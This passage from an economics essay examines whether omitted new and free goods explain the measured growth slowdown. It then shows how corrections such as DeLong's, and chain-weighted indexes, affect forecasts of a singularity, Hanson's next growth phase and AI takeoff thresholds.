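| Byrne and colleagues | Business output per hour | 0.30 in 1978–1995, 0.49 in 1995–2004, 0.18 in 2004–2014 | It rose, then fell |
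| Aghion and colleagues | Productivity of non-farm businesses | 0.52 in 1983–1995, 0.48 in 1996–2005, 0.65 in 2006–2013 | Slightly |
| Atalay and colleagues | Manufacturing productivity | 0.8 on average | Unclear from an average |
| Argente and colleagues | Consumer spending, 1959–2019 | Near zero at first, −0.3 to −1.0 on average | No, it became negative |
| Sears study in City Journal | Consumption of goods, 1900–1990 | 1.5 on average, more before the war | No, it fell |

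The largest increase from one period to the next is 0.19 points, about a ninth of what the test requires. Some methods give larger increases. When Aghion and his coauthors measure market share by payroll instead of employment, missing growth rises by 0.42 points after 2005. But measured productivity growth fell by 1.7 points at the same time, so the increase would explain only a quarter of the American slowdown.

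The bias could still rise. *The Price of Intelligence* (2026), which builds a price index for AI services, points out that their quality has to be estimated from test scores, which stop rising once systems do well enough on the test.

### Free goods and longer lives

The missing growth may come from free products rather than from errors in price indexes. Many of the products that spread fastest after 2004, such as social networks and online video, take up their users' time but charge little or nothing. If people stop buying films and watch free videos they like better, measured output can fall even though they are better off. Americans aged 15 and over spend only 15% of their time at work, so even a modest improvement in the rest of their lives could be worth a lot. As free products spread, official statistics would miss more of these gains.

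Syverson (2016), in *Challenges to Mismeasurement Explanations for the U.S. Productivity Slowdown*, calculates how large these gains would have to be. American output per hour grew by 2.8% a year in 1995–2004 but 1.3% a year from 2005 to 2015. Without that slowdown, output in 2015 would have been about $2.7 trillion higher, or $8,400 per person. For mismeasurement to explain the whole gap, the unmeasured benefits of new technology would have to be worth $8,400 more per person in 2015 than in 2004.

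The largest estimate Syverson found of the internet's value to consumers, which includes a generous allowance for the time they spend online, is less than a third of the missing output. Most of the others are less than a tenth. He also calculates that the true productivity of the industries that make and service digital technology would have had to rise by 363% in eleven years to account for the gap.

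Estimates of the effect on growth are small too. Byrne and his coauthors cite work by Erik Brynjolfsson and Joo Hee Oh, who valued free digital services by the time people spent using them. The gains were equivalent to about 0.3 percentage points of business-sector growth a year in 2002–2011. Counting advertising-funded entertainment as part of household consumption barely changes growth, because advertising is a small and fairly stable share of the economy.

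Free entertainment also existed in the 1960s. Advertising funded American broadcast television, and output figures left out most of what viewers gained from it. A fair comparison would add the benefits of free television to output in the 1960s as well as those of free video in the 2010s.

Longer lives are potentially a much larger omission. City Journal describes a second new study, in which two Stanford economists use how much people will pay to reduce their risk of death to infer how much they value the rest of their lives. The economists conclude that American lifetime well-being may have risen more than fivefold since 1940, while conventional consumption figures imply that it roughly doubled. They warn that the inputs are hard to measure and that small changes in them can greatly alter the result.

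Even a large omission can explain a slowdown only if it grew. Gordon cites calculations by Nordhaus in which counting longer lives adds less to American growth after 1950 than before. World life expectancy also rose faster between 1950 and 1975 than in the following 25 years. Including longer lives would therefore probably make the slowdown larger.

### Output and well-being

An economy can produce more than its statistics record, and people can also gain in ways that output statistics aren't meant to measure. If a computer becomes twice as fast and the price index ignores it, statisticians have mismeasured output. When a family plays football in the park, output includes the ball but not their enjoyment. Byrne and his coauthors put most of the benefit of free digital services in the second category, because users produce it with their own time. Schreyer, who examined consumer prices in OECD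 countries, likewise argues that the benefits of free and truly novel products belong in separate measures of well-being.

DeLong's adjusted series already includes gains in well-being that national accounts leave out, so a researcher who uses it cannot exclude free goods such as videos merely because national accountants do. The better reasons to doubt that free goods explain the slowdown are that the estimated gains from them are too small and came too late.

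The distinction between output and well-being does matter for the theory behind hyperbolic growth, though, because people can reinvest only output. The enjoyment people get from free videos, for example, cannot fund a laboratory. So even if well-being had kept accelerating after 1960, this would not show that output was still feeding back into faster growth.

### From American statistics to world output

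Nearly all of these estimates are for the United States, but the fitted curves describe the world. The United States produced roughly a fifth of world output in the 1990s, so if the bias rose only there, it would have had to rise by about eight points to offset the global slowdown.

Byrne and his coauthors found that errors in computer prices became less important in the United States because production had moved abroad. This result does not carry over to the world, because those computers still count towards world output. If computers made up 3% of world output and every country's index had the same errors, the widening of the annual gap from 8 to 12 points would have added 0.12 points to the bias.

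Evidence from other rich countries gives little support to the idea that unmeasured digital gains explain the slowdown. Syverson notes that productivity growth also slowed in at least two dozen other advanced economies after about 2004. The slowdown was no larger in countries that produced or used more information technology, although one would expect it to be larger there if unmeasured digital gains were the cause.

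In poorer countries, the bias may have risen for a different reason. As incomes grew, more people could afford new goods, so the unmeasured gains should have grown too. As a rough estimate of this effect, the version of DeLong's correction that exempts the first $300 of income rises from 0.56 percentage points a year in the 1960s to 0.66 in the 1990s at world average incomes. The average hides large differences between countries, so the true increase may be larger, but it would have to be about 18 times this estimate to offset the fall in growth.

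## What corrected series imply for forecasts of an economic takeoff

Some forecasters fit a curve to past world output and extend it to a singularity year, Hanson projects the next growth phase from earlier ones, and others choose a growth rate that would count as a takeoff. DeLong's correction can move the date of a singularity or of Hanson's next phase by years or decades, but it barely changes when growth would cross a high threshold. How statisticians measure new goods in the future could matter much more.

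### Singularity years that have passed

Several fitted curves should already have reached infinity:

| Fit | Quantity | New-goods correction | Singularity |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Impacts, projecting from dates between 1300 and 1950 | Output | No | Late twentieth century |
| Hanson's hyperbola | Output | Yes | 2004 |
| Korotayev and Malkov | Output | No | 2006 |
| Korotayev and Malkov | Population | Not applicable | 2014 |
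| Roodman's model, DeLong's figures to 2000 | Output | Probably | 2022 (median) |
| Von Foerster, Mora and Amiot | Population | Not applicable | 13 November 2026 |

The output forecasts failed with and without a correction. The dates forecast from population also failed, and no price correction could change that. Roodman reports that population growth peaked at 2.1% a year in 1968 and has since fallen by half, so world population stopped following von Foerster's curve decades before the curve reached infinity.

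The 2022 date is a median, so the model implied a 50% chance of a later explosion. Slow growth is stronger evidence against the forecast than the passing of 2022. A hyperbola with the model's exponent and a 2022 explosion grows by 19% a year in 2012. But in Roodman's series, which ends in 2019, world output took 19 years to double after 2000 and grew by 3.5% a year in the 2010s.

Restarting the forecast from that growth rate gives much later dates. With 2015 as the midpoint of the decade and the long-span exponents from DeLong's two series, the waiting-time formula gives a singularity in about 2066 without the correction, or about 2063 if the correction rate stayed at 0.69 percentage points a year. That difference of about three years is small compared with the effect of choosing among Roodman's four samples, which moves his date by up to 32 years. Some equations that fit accelerating growth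 have no singularity at all.

Roodman treats the infinity as a sign that the model leaves out something that becomes important as growth speeds up. In one simulation, he added natural resources that the economy uses up. This brought the explosion forward by about a thousand years, but the resources collapsed when output took off, and output fell to zero with them. A difference of three years hardly matters if a singularity year is only a rough date for some large change, possibly for the worse.

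### Hanson's next growth phase

Hanson assumes that the next transition will resemble past ones in how much growth speeds up and how much output rises beforehand. In his constant-elasticity version, each phase doubled roughly 150 to 240 times as fast as the one before, if the growth of animal brains counts as the phase before hunting. A similar speedup would shorten the industrial doubling time of 6.3 years to between 1.3 and 2.3 weeks. His sum of four exponentials, which includes some smaller speedups, gives a new doubling time of anywhere from under three weeks to four years.

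In Hanson's illustration, the new phase first becomes noticeable in 2041, and by 2047 output has grown by a larger factor than in the previous two million years. *Testing My Growth Model*, a later post on his blog Overcoming Bias, forecasts a transition to an economy that doubles every month or faster. The transition would take less than five years and happen at some point in the next century or so.

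The correction has little effect on the forecast speed of the next phase. Removing it lengthens the doubling time for 1950–2000 from 15.0 to 17.7 years. If doubling times in the constant-elasticity version rose in the same proportion, they would be 7.4 years for industry and about 1.5 to 2.7 weeks for the next phase. Using the sum of four terms instead of the constant-elasticity version could change the next phase's doubling time to four years.

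The date is more sensitive to the corrections. Hanson measures the length of a phase by how many doublings it adds to output. Hunting added 8.9 and farming 7.6. If industry lasts as many doublings as one of those phases, the next phase should have begun in 1976 (matching farming) or 1996 (matching hunting). But two of industry's doublings come from DeLong's fourfold correction, and without them industry had added only about 7.2 by 2000. At the pace of 2000–2019, it would have matched farming in about 2008 and would match hunting in about 2033, so one of the two dates would still be ahead. This is a rough calculation, and a proper test would refit the model to the unadjusted series.

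Hanson's other way of counting doublings gives 2067 or 2075. There is little evidence for any of these dates, because there have been so few transitions. Cold Takes says there is no strong reason to expect growth phases to follow a regular pattern and calls the projection a best guess if they do. The timing may also be unreliable, because when Hanson checked his results using only data up to 1900, industry became the largest term in 2060 instead of 2020, although its doubling time hardly changed.

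### Growth thresholds

Other forecasters define a takeoff by its speed. Under Paul Christiano's test, which AI Impacts quotes, a takeoff is slow if world output doubles over a complete four-year interval before it first doubles within a single year. Coefficient Giving's *Could advanced AI drive explosive economic growth*, by Tom Davidson, cites Ajeya Cotra's definition of transformative AI as AI that makes world output grow by 20–30% a year, about ten times as fast as now. Davidson sets the threshold for explosive growth at 30% a year.

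A four-year doubling requires log growth of

ln 2 / 4 = 0.173

or 17.3% a year, which is the same as 18.9% compounded annually. Growth of 3.5% would have to rise by 13.8 points to get there, and DeLong's correction supplies one twentieth of that. Over four years it adds 2.8% to output, when the threshold requires 100%.

If output follows a hyperbola with an exponent of 0.55, growth reaches 17.3% about ten and a half years before the singularity. Adding 0.69 percentage points to growth makes it reach 17.3% five months earlier and Davidson's 30% two months earlier.

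The correction also leaves the answer to Christiano's test unchanged. On a hyperbola, output doubles whenever the time left before the singularity shrinks to a fraction r = 2^(−B) of what it was. A doubling that takes four years therefore ends when 4r/(1 − r) years are left, and the first doubling within one year starts when 1/(1 − r) years are left. The four-year doubling finishes first if

4r > 1

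which means B < 2. With B = 0.55, it finishes 8.6 years before the singularity, and the one-year doubling starts 3.2 years before. Every estimate of the exponent for world output, corrected or not, is well below 2.

Hanson's next growth phase would probably fail the test for a slow takeoff, which requires output to double over a complete four-year interval before it doubles within a single year. In his illustration, the new phase raises growth by less than 0.4% of its previous rate in 2040 and by 6% in 2041, then dominates the economy within a few years. On those figures, the one-year doubling would come first. Whether history supports a slow or a fast takeoff therefore depends much more on whether growth is modeled as smooth acceleration or as separate phases than on the correction.

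A correction matters more when the threshold is a multiple of current growth. In *Against GDP as a metric for AI timelines and takeoff speeds*, the AI forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo quotes a version of Cotra's definition that requires a tenfold acceleration. Correcting the current growth rate from 3.5% to 4.2% would raise that threshold from 35% to 42%.

### Why measured growth could stay low

If AI brings many new goods at once, ordinary price indexes will miss part of the gain, as they did with electric lamps. Official growth could also stay low for a reason that a new-goods correction does not address.

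American statisticians use chain-weighting. They average the growth rates of the quantities of different goods, weighting each by its share of spending, and update the shares continually. The older method used prices from one fixed year, and its results depended heavily on the year chosen, according to a 1995 government article quoted in the comments on *What do GDP growth curves really mean*. Falling computer prices had made this problem urgent.

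Under chain-weighting, a good counts for less as its share of spending falls. Suppose that AI services take 5% of spending and double in quantity every year, while everything else grows by 2%. Output then grows by about

0.05 × 100 + 0.95 × 2 = 6.9%

If AI services become so cheap that their share of spending drops to 1%, growth falls to about 3%, although their quantity still doubles every year. For output to grow by 30% a year while the rest of the economy grows by 3%, the goods that double every year would need to make up about 28% of spending.

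*The ambiguous effect of full automation + new goods on GDP growth* (Trammell, 2025) gives a more extreme example. At first the economy produces only one good, and its quantity grows by 2% a year. A breakthrough then raises productivity growth to 30% and makes a second good possible. People have enough of the first good, so they put all the extra capacity into the second, and after 14 years they consume 66 units of it for each unit of the first. From then on, productivity doubles every year for the first good and stops growing for the second. Since the first good takes only 1/67 of spending, output grows by 1.5% a year. Without the second good, output would have grown by 100% a year, but everyone would have been worse off.

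The new good in this example goes on sale at a price at which nobody yet wants any, so the index misses no gain when it arrives. Growth falls because people spend their money differently as they get richer. Feenstra's variety formula assumes instead that rich and poor people facing the same prices divide their budgets in the same proportions. Trammell (2026), in *GDP and prosperity across technology paths*, shows that without this assumption, measured growth can depend on the order in which goods arrive, even if the economy ends up producing exactly the same things.

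In another of Trammell's examples, productivity grows hyperbolically for each good and reaches infinity for one good after another. By the time a good becomes free, people have moved their spending to newer goods that are still scarce, and total output grows at a constant rate. *Non-Exponential Growth Theory* (Horii 2023) also explains steady measured growth by new goods, with a constant number arriving each year. If economies work like this, a smooth output series is weak evidence that technology is advancing smoothly.

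These results depend on how quickly people tire of each good. In a comment on Trammell's 2025 post, Jess Riedel argues that the slow growth comes almost entirely from the assumed preferences. He expects rapid growth as long as some people have wants with no natural limit, such as exploring other galaxies. Riedel also sees no easy alternative in measuring output at fixed prices. A transistor cost about $1,000 in 1949, and at that price today's transistors would be worth far more than everything else in the economy.

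Trammell agrees that explosive growth is plausible, because robots that can build more robots could multiply extremely fast. But he thinks something in fixed supply, such as land or human contact, might limit measured output. He gives about even odds that growth never exceeds ten times its current rate. World growth might therefore never reach Davidson's 30%, even if AI transformed most production.

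### AI in national accounts

So far, much of AI's measurable effect has been investment. *Artificial Intelligence and the US Economy* (2026) finds that spending on information technology and AI has given exceptional support to demand, but that AI itself is hard to isolate because it is spread across categories such as semiconductors, software and research, and often nobody can tell which services contain it. The paper projects that as new data centres begin selling services, their revenue will add about as much to GDP as the investment needed to expand capacity.

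Turning that revenue into quantities requires a price index for AI. *The Price of Intelligence* reports that most existing measures follow the cheapest model that reaches a fixed test score, but an index for national accounts has to cover models of every quality. If that index understated the annual fall in prices by 50 percentage points, and AI services bought by final users were 1% of output, measured growth would be 0.5 percentage points too low, which is close to DeLong's correction rate. The error would be 5 points if those services were 10% of output. Errors in the price of AI that companies use to make other things mostly cancel out in total output, because statisticians subtract those purchases.

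Prices are only one of the measurement problems. *A New Theory of Value for Post-AGI Economics* (2026) summarises work by Coyle and Poquiz, who list free outputs, changes in quality, reorganised production and inputs from abroad among the difficulties AI creates for national accounts.

*GDP-B* (Collis, Diewert and colleagues, 2025) proposes a broader measure of output that includes the gains from free goods. It estimates these gains for products such as Facebook and smartphone cameras through experiments that give people a financial reason to answer truthfully. Trammell thinks perfect surveys of this kind would solve the usual new-goods problem but not the problem caused by changing budgets. *A New Theory of Value for Post-AGI Economics* objects that the answers may reflect preferences that the products have manipulated.

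### Matching the threshold to the data

Forecasters set the 30% threshold for a takeoff at ten times official growth of about 3% a year. If they later test it against figures that include a correction for AI-made goods, they may declare a takeoff even though growth has not risen tenfold in either the official or the corrected series. Suppose official growth rises from 3.5% to 12% and the new correction adds 20 percentage points. Corrected growth of 32% would cross the threshold, but it would be only 7.6 times its earlier rate of 4.2%, and official growth would be only 3.4 times its earlier rate.

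The opposite mismatch makes a forecast look less accurate than it is. If a researcher fits a curve to DeLong's adjusted series up to 2000 and compares it with official figures afterwards, official growth will be 0.69 points a year lower than the curve predicts. After 20 years, official output will be 13% below the curve, even if the economy has followed the curve exactly.

Leaving new-goods corrections out of both the historical baseline and the forecast avoids most of the inconsistency between them, but official methods also change. According to DeLong, Maddison's figures are Laspeyres estimates, whereas the United States now uses chain-weighting. When prices of AI services are falling quickly, the two methods could give very different growth rates. A forecaster should therefore specify the index as well as the threshold, and calculate recent growth by the same method. A forecast can include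 the benefits of new goods if the historical baseline does too.

### Other signs of a takeoff

In *Are We Approaching an Economic Singularity?*, Nordhaus looks beyond output growth and builds a model to examine mainly how easily information capital, such as computers and software, can replace other inputs to production. Overcoming Bias' *Failed Singularity Model* describes a simulation in which the labour supply is constant, technology makes capital 10% more productive every year, and the elasticity of substitution between labour and information capital is 1.25. Because this elasticity is above 1, capital takes a growing share of income, and growth accelerates even though the pace of innovation stays constant.

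Nordhaus derived six predictions from the model, and the evidence contradicted four of them. Productivity growth, for example, should speed up as the singularity approaches, but it had slowed. He concluded that a singularity was unlikely before 2100, according to the forum summary *Are we approaching the singularity?*

The productivity test depends on price indexes, but their omission of new goods could explain the test's failure only if the resulting bias had grown by far more than the American studies suggest. Another of Nordhaus's tests, whether capital's share of income is approaching 100%, avoids this problem. The share is one sum of money divided by another from the same year, so any correction to the price index cancels out. Trammell suggests that legislators who disagree about whether AI will destroy wages could now pass a basic income that takes effect only if capital's share crosses,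 say, 80%.

Nordhaus published the final version in 2021, so his tests provide little evidence about the effects of more recent AI. Jones and Tonetti reach a related conclusion using a model calibrated to past automation in the United States. In their model, tasks that machines still do poorly are "weak links" that slow the acceleration even when machines do other tasks very well.

Kokotajlo objects to using output at all, for a different reason. He wants to predict when people will lose most of their ability to reduce the risks from AI, and he argues that this could happen years before growth accelerates. An AI system that costs a million dollars a day to run would be too expensive to replace many workers, but it might still help a faction take power. Governments might also keep their best systems secret, or companies might need years to build the factories and robots that raise output.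 Growth could then jump from 3% to 300% a year without a period of 30% growth in between.

Kokotajlo argues that output is a poor guide to the timing, though he doesn't claim that events must happen in this order. His historical example is European colonialism. By 1700 European powers ruled most of the Americas and dominated the oceans, but he dates the real acceleration of world output to around 1850. In DeLong's adjusted series the acceleration begins in 1800, which is still a century too late to have given warning of European dominance.
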